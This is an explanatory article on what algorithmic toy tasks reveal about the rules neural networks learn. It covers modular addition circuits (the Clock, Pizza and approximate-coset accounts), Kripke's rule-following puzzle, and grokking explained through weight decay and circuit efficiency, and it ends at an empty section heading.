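# What algorithmic toy tasks reveal about the rules neural networks learn

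## What does it mean for a network to learn a rule?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from examples. Nobody writes the rule for the task into the program, so when a trained network gives right answers, researchers still have to find out what rule, if any, produces them. They study this question with toy tasks, which are small artificial problems such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. The experimenter knows the exact rule for each task and can generate data at will with a computer.

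The intended rule is the function the experimenter wants the network to learn, defined on all valid inputs, not just those in the training data. A look-alike rule is a different function that agrees or nearly agrees with the intended rule on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. Much of the research is about finding out which rule a network has learned.

### Training and the transformer

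Modular addition is a common toy task in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, for example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network is trained on a set of these problems with their answers.

A network's layers of simple units pass numbers to one another, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. The network computes answers for a batch of problems, a formula called the loss measures how bad those answers are, and an optimisation algorithm moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. This loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes the algorithm as searching for the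 best function among those the model can express, a set often limited by the number of weights.

Many experiments add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, the one with smaller weights gets a smaller penalty. The penalty shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only where a low loss requires it.

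The seed is the random starting point of a training run. It usually fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, and it can matter more than test scores suggest. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a speech recognition model that differed only in seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. The runs shared their initial weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and the random switching-off of units during training.

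Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Software splits a transformer's input into pieces called tokens. In ordinary text a token is a word or part of a word, but in a toy task it may be a digit, a whole number or the plus sign. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a transformer turns input into output. For "55 + 71 =", the process is roughly as follows.

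An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. Attention then moves information between positions. At the equals sign, an attention head computes a query vector, and for each available token it computes a key and a value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head adds to the vector at the equals sign. That vector then carries information about both 55 and 71. Next, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, suppresses the weakly active ones, and projects the result back to the original size. A toy network may have a single round of attention and MLP, while a large language model has dozens. The last step produces a logit, or raw score, for each possible output token, and the softmax function converts the logits into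 probabilities. After successful training, 13 has the highest logit.

### Three separate claims

Someone who reports that a network "has learned addition" may mean that it gives correct answers on in-distribution inputs, which are drawn in the same way as the training data. They may instead mean that it computes the right function on the whole domain, including out-of-distribution inputs such as numbers with more digits than any in training. Or they may mean that the network's procedure, the sequence of internal steps by which it computes its output, is the one the experimenter expected.

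A small invented example shows how the claims differ. Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the training data cover n from 1 to 10. One network stores the ten answers and outputs 55, the last of them, for anything larger. It makes no mistakes on the training distribution but is wrong at n = 11, where the sum is 66. A second network keeps a running total (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on) and is right for every n. A third multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result (11 × 12 ÷ 2 = 66). It is also right for every n, but an experimenter looking inside it for a running total would not find one. A network can also follow the expected procedure without computing the right function. With room for only twenty steps, it could keep a correct running total and still fail at n = 50.

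A look-alike rule can also go undetected within the training range if the cases that expose it are rare. In adding two numbers of up to five digits, the longest possible chain of carries occurs when the last digits sum to ten or more and every other pair of digits sums to nine, as in 44,445 + 55,555. With randomly drawn digits, the chance of this is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about one in 22,000. A network that failed only on these sums would score above 99.99%.

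Real networks show the same gaps. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) further trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained language model, on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. Its exact match, the share of problems on which the whole answer is correct, was 94.44% within that range, 0.10% with one or two more digits, and zero with three or four more. They caution that longer sums test whether a model can represent long numerals as well as whether it can add them, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

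Barman and colleagues also gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, an explicit rule for adding column by column from the right and asked it to write out the state after every step. On 100 five-digit sums, it gave 90 correct answers, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of states. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model carried out the rule it was given. The result does not show how the model reached the other 66 answers, because what a model writes need not match what it computes internally.

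Modular addition is the best-known case of a network learning an unexpected procedure. The small transformer that Beckmann and Queloz discuss represents the numbers as angles and adds them by rotation around a circle, so the sum wraps around automatically. A person would instead add the numbers and then subtract the modulus.

Networks that behave identically can differ internally, for a simple mathematical reason. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights and no other operations, which turn an input x into W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the values in the middle of the network but leaves the output the same for every input, because the Q's cancel. With one unit per layer, weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of 1 and 6. Weight decay penalises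 the first pair less, because its squares sum to 13 rather than 37. The minimum sum is 12, when both weights equal √6. In the general case, Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions with the smallest sum of squares all share one pattern of similarities between their internal representations, a restriction that good generalisation alone does not impose.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found a similar freedom in trained networks. They studied 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, trained to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the units that carried the odd-or-even information, the researchers copied the values of a few units from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the output changed accordingly. The smallest set that passed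 this test at least 90% of the time contained two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one. This measure is coarse, because two networks could follow the same steps but spread the same information over different numbers of units. Differences in internal layout therefore don't prove that the networks follow different procedures.

### Kripke's quus

The classic statement that examples never fix a rule comes from philosophy. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person may all along have meant a different function, "quus":

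x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If the aim is to go on as before, perhaps the right answer is 5.

The sceptic's suggestion is absurd, as Kripke agreed, but it is hard to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the replies. One is that the person learned a general method for adding and not a list of sums, but the instructions for the method can be reinterpreted in the same way. Another is that the person meant addition because they were disposed to answer 125. But dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too large for any brain to add, and a sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. This reply also cannot easily account for mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry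 will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions settle what a person means, that answer correctly applies some other function. In Kripke's discussion, appealing to the simplicity of addition also fails. As the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, Kripke was expounding the argument as it arose from reading Wittgenstein, not endorsing it.

Only part of this carries over to neural networks. On the usual reading, Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what the person meant, even if the person has perfect memory and self-knowledge. In a toy task, the experimenter stipulates the intended rule. A trained network with fixed weights also gives a definite answer for 68 + 57, which anyone can check by running it.

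The gap between examples and rule does carry over. The full table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. If the training data omits one entry, 113 different functions fit the rest. If it omits ten, 113¹⁰ functions do, or about 3 × 10²⁰. If the numbers can be any size, infinitely many functions fit. Barman and colleagues accordingly treat the training data as the counterpart of the person's past sums, and conclude that a test on longer sums only adds to the finite record. A network that passes at 20 digits could still be following a quus-like rule that breaks at 21.

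Such tests are still useful because each one eliminates many look-alike rules. A network always ends up with some function, so something besides the data must determine which one, whether the architecture, the training method, weight decay or the random seed.

### Why researchers use toy tasks

It is difficult even to pose the question properly for a large language model. In *Achieving and Understanding Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Systematic Reasoning in Small-Scale Transformers*, Nam, Abdool and colleagues (2022) observed that when such a model solves a problem that looks new, its training data may have covered the whole space of such problems, and outsiders cannot check. In a toy task, the experimenter generates the training data and so knows exactly what is missing from it. The experimenter can also easily generate new test cases and use the known rule to find the right answer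 to each.

Synthetic data also let researchers change one thing at a time. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) varied the mix of easy and hard problems while keeping the task, model and training procedure fixed, so any change in the results had to come from the mix. A toy network is also small enough that researchers can search it for a circuit, a part that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation. They can then test the finding by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see whether the behaviour depends on it.

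Nam and colleagues used most of these advantages in one study. They trained three-layer transformers on a Sudoku technique in a 6×6 grid, which is to decide whether a digit must go in a given cell because no other cell in its row, column or box can hold it. The rule is the same for every row, column and digit, but each network's training left out some cases. Some networks had no examples of the technique applied to cells in two of the six rows, some had none applied along a column, and some had none with two of the six digits. All of them solved new puzzles of the kind they had trained on almost perfectly. When training also included simpler component exercises covering the full range of cases, the networks did well on unseen rows and on columns. On unseen digits, most stayed near 50% accuracy, which is what guessing yes or no would give.

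The networks' written steps showed that they checked the right cells in the right order and went wrong only in judging whether an empty cell could hold the digit. Maps of the attention weights suggested why. In a puzzle about the digit 3, the networks attended to the 3 already in the same row, but when the digits were swapped so that the same puzzle was about 4, they did not attend to the 4. The researchers traced this to the prompts, where the digit appeared at a different position in one of the component exercises than in the full task. After they padded that exercise to match the full task's format, accuracy on unseen digits rose to 94.4%. The networks had failed largely because they depended on the digit's position in the prompt, rather than because they could not reason about new digits.

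The Sudoku study examined both the network's behaviour on shifted inputs and its internals, the two kinds of evidence available in this field. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) similarly combines deliberate changes to the input with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether particular information can be read from a network's internal values.

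Behavioral tests and internal evidence cannot replace each other. Testing a network on shifted inputs can show that it learned the wrong function, but cannot distinguish two procedures that compute the same function. He and colleagues constructed a recurrent network and a one-way chain of units whose outputs, read after a fixed delay, have identical probabilities for every input. No number of input–output trials at that delay can tell them apart, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Internal evidence also has weaknesses. For example, a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

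## How do networks compute modular addition?

Modular addition has so few possible inputs that a researcher can test a trained network on all of them. These tests show which function the network computes, but not how. The networks that researchers have reverse-engineered use trigonometry, though researchers still disagree about whether they all use it in the same way.

### The experiment

For a modulus p, usually a prime, the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. The experimenter trains the network on some of the p² possible pairs of inputs and tests it on the rest.

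The best-known version comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which used p = 113 and trained a network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP units. It read three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gave a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. It soon fitted the training pairs but took around 10,000 passes through them to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the others, a delay that researchers call grokking.

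Each number has its own token, so 55 and 56 start as unrelated symbols, with no digits in common and nothing to mark one as larger. The network has to learn any order among the numbers from the training pairs. Because a + b equals b + a, a network that memorised its training pairs and ignored which input came first could answer the test pairs whose reversed versions were in the training data. These make up about 30% of the test pairs, so a score near 100% requires more than memorisation and this symmetry.

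### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how their network adds numbers as angles on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It uses several such circles, each with its own frequency f. On the circle with frequency f, the number a sits at the angle 2πfa/p, so each step from one number to the next covers f/p of a full turn. The embedding holds this position as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. If x and y are the angles of a and b, the attention and MLP layers together compute the coordinates of the combined angle from two standard identities:

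cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The output weights then compare the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c. The result is cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p), which equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies, giving each frequency a weight α:

logit of c ≈ Σ α_f cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p)

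With p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the ordinary sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. With f = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, the position of 2. The scores for all seven candidates, with both weights equal to 1, are as follows.

| Candidate c | f = 1 | f = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
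| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer, 2, already has the highest score, but its score is 1 and the answers 1 and 3 each score 0.62. Different numbers are neighbours on the second circle, so adding it widens the gap, raising the correct answer's score to 2 while the highest wrong score falls to 0.40. Adding f = 3, the only other distinct frequency for p = 7, would give the correct answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer a score of exactly −0.5.

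Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113 and f = 1 alone, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the numbers next to it. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five give the right answer a score of 5 and its neighbours a score of about −1.97.

Several checks support this account. The weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and 433 of the 512 MLP units closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The ablations are stronger evidence because they test what the network depends on. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The output weights depend on the MLP through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for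 each frequency. Without those directions the loss was 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this procedure the Clock and reported that some networks use a different one. The identities above require multiplication, which an MLP unit cannot do directly. The unit adds up its inputs and applies a simple function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Attention can multiply, because it scales the information from one position by a weight that depends on the tokens. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared one-layer transformers that had ordinary attention with ones whose attention weights were fixed at a constant value, using p = 59.

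They identified the Clock in the network with ordinary attention. In the other network they found an algorithm they called the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 4 in the example above lies in the direction 231.4°, and doubling that angle gives 462.9°, the same combined angle as before. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices. The network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t and a pair of ReLU units can produce an absolute value.

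The weakness of this method is that a midpoint can fall close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint exactly at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In general, the distance from the centre is |cos(πf(a − b)/p)|, and this factor scales the scores:

Clock: cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p)
Pizza: |cos(πf(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p)

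The extra factor lets us tell the procedures apart by comparing pairs with the same answer. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. With f = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. A network with a second circle still answers correctly, because at f = 2 the factor for 6 + 3 is 0.90.

Zhong and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistic called distance irrelevance. It is close to 0 if the right answer's logit depends only on the difference a − b, and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters. Their network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. They also measured how the logits respond to small changes in the two embeddings. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one should have the same effect. The similarity between the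 two effects was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention. When they blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions, networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention to switch.

These results describe only a minority of the networks in the study. Among one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, 34.31% had circular embeddings by the researchers' measure, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later detailed analysis. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless cites their work among the evidence that circular structure is a robust regularity. The measure may partly explain the low percentages, because it required the four main directions of variation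 in the embeddings to be almost pure waves. A network with two equally strong circles can fail that test, since those directions may mix the circles.

### A vote among units

A single MLP unit gives only a rough indication of the answer. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a network combines many units. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, with p = 23 and usually on the full table of sums. After training, each unit's input weights formed a cosine wave of one frequency, shifted by an angle φ, and its output weights formed a wave of the same frequency, shifted by 2φ. Among units with the same frequency, the shifts were spread evenly around the circle.

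This even spread cancels the units' errors. The theory in the paper uses squaring in place of ReLU, which keeps the algebra short. If x, y and z are the angles of a, b and the candidate c, a unit with shift φ contributes

[cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ)]² × cos(z + 2φ)

to the candidate's logit. Multiplied out, this contains one term without φ, which is cos²((x − y)/2) × cos(x + y − z). All the other terms rise and fall with φ, so they average to zero over evenly spread shifts. He, Wang and colleagues describe this as majority voting. Each unit casts a noisy vote, and the part on which the units agree peaks at the right answer.

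That common part is the Pizza formula with its extra factor squared. With ReLU units, the same averaging gives the factor |cos(πf(a − b)/p)| unsquared. This fits Zhong and colleagues' findings, because this network adds the two embeddings before the hidden layer and has no attention to multiply them.

The vote takes place within each frequency, and the network also needs a range of frequencies. If all of them have equal weight, the squared version produces a main peak at a + b and two smaller false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, scores 1.25. The false peaks at 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 + 4) each score 0.375, and every other candidate scores −0.5. He, Wang and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator function". The network still gives the right answer as long as the main peak is the highest.

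### Does the Clock occur in practice?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that the two kinds of attention lead to different procedures. They looked at the values that enter the MLP units, before ReLU, and analysed all units of one frequency together. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, these values would trace a circle. In networks with ordinary attention, they filled a disc, which is the shape that midpoints make, and the result was nearly the same with constant attention. The networks examined included two that Zhong and colleagues had released, one with each kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is plausible in theory but does not arise naturally.

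This conflicts less with the results of Nanda and colleagues than it may seem. They fitted their formulas to the MLP units after ReLU, and ReLU can itself create terms in a + b, as the voting calculation shows. But they also found products of sines and cosines in two of the four attention heads, which suggests that attention did some of the multiplying.

Data in the appendix of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count against merging the Clock and the Pizza completely. Over hundreds of training runs, the test based on small changes to the embeddings separated networks with the two kinds of attention quite well, although some overlapped. In networks with ordinary attention, a few units carried a term for the combined angle even before ReLU. The evidence fits two separate types less well than a mixture, in which ordinary attention does a little of the multiplication that defines the Clock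 and the MLP does the rest as in the Pizza.

The training method seems to matter less than the architecture. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention on addition modulo 31, using more than ten learning rules. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every run, so none of the networks used the Pizza algorithm. The result may not carry over to transformers, because these networks received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found the least Pizza-like behaviour in networks of that design.

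The learning rules did change how many units the network used. With standard training, it used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in its first hidden layer. A rule that gave every unit a learning signal of the same size raised this to about 254.

Sager and colleagues also showed why a good fit is weak evidence for either procedure. They generated artificial logits from the Pizza formula and found that the Clock's cosines explained 81% of the variance. In networks they trained in the standard way, the same cosines explained only 57%, far below the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported. The fitted cosines alone still gave the right answer for every held-out pair. Much of the remaining variance differed between seeds, so there was little sign of a second procedure common to all the runs.

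### Approximate cosets

Another way to reconcile the Clock and the Pizza is to describe both more abstractly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that they are two versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 91 = 7 × 13, the theorem lets someone add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. For example, 50 + 51 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Mathematicians call each list a coset. The only number below 91 in both cosets is 10, which is therefore the sum modulo 91.

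A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split like this. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. In the example with p = 7, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are neighbours at f = 1, while 5, 2 and 6 are neighbours at f = 2. Only 2, the right answer, belongs to both sets. They proved that a first-layer unit with wave-shaped weights becomes active only on an approximate coset that contains the right answer. The network finds the answer by combining many such units.

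They also calculated how many frequencies the procedure needs. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random for modulus n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

A single frequency already puts the right answer first, but a comfortable lead requires more. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for n = 113, and 13 are enough for a modulus of one million. The required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, or O(log n). In trained networks with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding used about n/2 frequencies.

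This does not settle Zhong and colleagues' original question of whether networks follow the same internal steps, because two networks can share a general strategy but carry it out differently. McCracken and colleagues compare their procedure to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections that programmers can implement in several ways. They say explicitly that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could compute the same features.

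The abstract description still makes predictions that could have failed, such as the growth in the number of frequencies. It also predicts that when the modulus has factors, networks will tend to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, as a procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem should. With a modulus of 66, all the architectures did so. But the description is loose, because almost any network that narrows down the answer with several periodic signals would fit it. Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks would be a more demanding test than more examples of the Clock or the Pizza.

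### Permutations and multiplication

Researchers have had a similar dispute about permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. There are 120 permutations of five objects, and performing any two in a row is equivalent to performing one of the 120. A network can learn the table of these combinations just as it learns an addition table. The permutations and the numbers under modular addition each form a group, which is a set with an operation that combines its elements and satisfies certain rules.

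In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn all groups by one method, which generalises the addition of angles. The network represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead.

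For example, the 24 permutations that move object 1 to position 4 form a coset. If one permutation moves object 1 to position 2, and the next moves whatever is in position 2 to position 4, their combination belongs to that coset. A few facts like this are enough to identify the combined permutation.

The two accounts are hard to separate because they overlap mathematically. A permutation can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, where "object 1 moves to position 4" is a single entry. Multiplying two such matrices combines the facts about positions in the way described above. The same pattern in the logits can therefore support either account, so a researcher has to find out what the individual units compute. McCracken and colleagues count the coset circuits as evidence for their own theory, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They conjecture that the theory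 holds for every group, but they tested only two extremes, modular addition and permutations.

How complicated a network's method appears can depend on the mathematical tools used to analyze it, as modular multiplication shows. Earlier analyses had suggested that networks use a messier method for multiplication than for addition, because the weights involved nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the wrong kind of frequency analysis. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitably chosen number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. The exponents add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ leaves a remainder of 6, the same as 5 × 4. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, the analysis showed that a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 used only a few frequencies,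 as in addition.

### Addition with pictures

The Fourier procedure also appears in a diffusion model, a very different kind of network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one to add modulo 23 using handwritten letters, from A for 0 to W for 22. Given pictures of T (19) and G (6), the model should draw C (2). The researchers held out each test pair in both orders, so the model could not succeed by swapping the inputs of a sum it had seen in training.

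When each letter had one fixed picture, the model used four main frequencies. The values entering its MLP contained the products of sines and cosines that the addition identities require, with the right signs, and the identities explained 87% to 96% of the variance in the relevant signals. These products were present before the MLP's non-linear step, so attention must have computed them. This pattern defines the Clock, and finding it here limits how far the conclusion of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues extends beyond the networks they examined.

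The task became harder with 256 different pictures of each letter. The original one-layer model failed to generalise, and making it wider did not help. Adding an MLP before the attention step brought validation accuracy to 94%. The MLP grouped different pictures of the same letter together, so that attention received something closer to a token.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the partly formed answer with a noisy picture of a wrong letter at different steps. The model could correct the letter if the swap came early, but never did if it came at about the 20th of 50 steps or later. The circular pattern in its activations faded at around the same point. The model did the arithmetic first and refined the picture in the later steps.

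### What full accuracy establishes

Addition modulo p has only p² possible input pairs, so a network that answers all of them correctly computes modular addition. Kripke's sceptic could always propose a rule that differs from ordinary addition on larger, untested numbers, but here no untested pairs remain on which another rule could differ.

The argument holds only for networks with perfect accuracy. In the experiments by Sager and colleagues, the networks with equal learning signals averaged 97.6% accuracy on held-out pairs, or about nine errors in 384. A network that makes nine errors computes a different function from modular addition, even if it adds angles in the expected way.

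Checking every input also requires a small enough addition table. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) refers to networks that add as many as 128 numbers modulo 974,269. That task has about 10⁷⁶⁶ possible inputs, so researchers can test only a sample and could miss a rare error.

Even perfect accuracy for p = 113 doesn't show whether a network can handle numbers outside its table. The network has no token for 113 or 200, and a newly added token would start with an untrained embedding and no place on any of the circles. The task also involves no digits or carrying, because every number is a single symbol. Testing whether a network can extend a rule to longer or larger numbers requires a task that accepts such numbers as inputs.

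## Why does a network first memorise and only later generalise?

A network's training accuracy is already perfect during the delay in grokking, so it is not obvious why more training on the same examples should help. The most developed explanation relies on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but some networks grok without it.

### The first grokking experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries in tables of mathematical operations. The operations were addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and composing permutations of five objects.

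The best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. (Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1.) Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about 100,000 updates and took close to a million to catch up. Loss on the held-out half, where higher is worse, rose for most of the first 100,000 updates.

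Such delays were typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rose closer together in time. For permutations, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the table increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing 5% would make the median time five to eight times longer.

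Memorising did not always lead to grokking. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues compared training methods and found that weight decay helped most, requiring less than half as much data as most of the others. But the million-update run on division used no weight decay.

### Three phases of training

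Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies their trained network used to add numbers as angles, so they could look for those frequencies earlier in training, using two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the logits, and it shows how well the Fourier procedure would do alone. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and is measured on the training pairs, so it shows how well the network can fit those pairs by other means, chiefly memorisation.

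| Phase | Updates | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the first phase, the network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies. In the second phase, the ordinary training and test losses barely move, but the rising excluded loss shows that the network increasingly depends on the frequencies for answers it had memorised. The sum of the squared weights falls during the second phase and drops sharply in the third, when the network removes what remains of the memorised solution.

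Gradual changes in the network can produce a sudden jump in accuracy because the network's answer is whichever candidate has the highest logit. Suppose that on an unseen pair the memorised part of the network gives some wrong answer a logit of 5, while the Fourier part slowly raises the right answer's logit from 0 to 10. The network is wrong until the right answer's logit passes 5 and right from then on. If most unseen pairs reach this point at about the same time, accuracy jumps. PAIR, a research group at Google, saw something similar in a task where the network had to ignore distracting digits. Most weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the generalising one, and the test loss dropped when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the distracting digits.

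Researchers can compute these measures only after training, because they need the finished network's frequencies. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that, even after fitting its training data, a network replaces its memorised solution with a general one because the general one produces the same logits with smaller weights.

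Varma and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that the loss keeps falling after accuracy reaches 100%. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, lowers the loss from 0.010 to 0.001. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits up, which usually takes larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. If two circuits both fit the data, this favours the one that produces larger logits from weights of a given size, which they call the more efficient circuit. The memorising circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. The general circuit grows slowly but is more efficient, so the network can lower its total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one.

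The amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, but a general circuit already gives the right answer to it. Suppose that, to produce the same logit, the general circuit needs squared weights that sum to 60 and the memorising circuit needs 0.04 per training example. With 1,000 examples the memorising circuit needs only 40 and is more efficient, but with 2,000 it needs 80 and is less efficient. The two are equally efficient at 1,500 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this invented case.

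Varma and colleagues checked the premise by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the Fourier procedure produced nearly all of their output. Only the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits as the dataset grew. Efficiency also varied a lot between random seeds.

The theory predicted that grokking could be reversed, an effect called "ungrokking". To test this, researchers trained a network on the whole addition table modulo 113 and then continued training it on only a small part of the table. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to near zero. Networks usually forget old skills when they train on something new, but this one saw only pairs it already knew. The threshold was about the same for every strength of weight decay tested. This fits the theory, in which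 the strength of weight decay does not change which circuit is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues also looked for "semi-grokking", a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The evidence for this is weaker. Among 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly ended this way, and one example settled at 83%. Many others hovered at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data and then generalised fully. They guess that longer training would have brought many of the semi-grokking runs to full accuracy too. Ungrokking is the stronger test of the theory, which didn't strictly require semi-grokking because one circuit could have dominated completely.

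### The length of the delay

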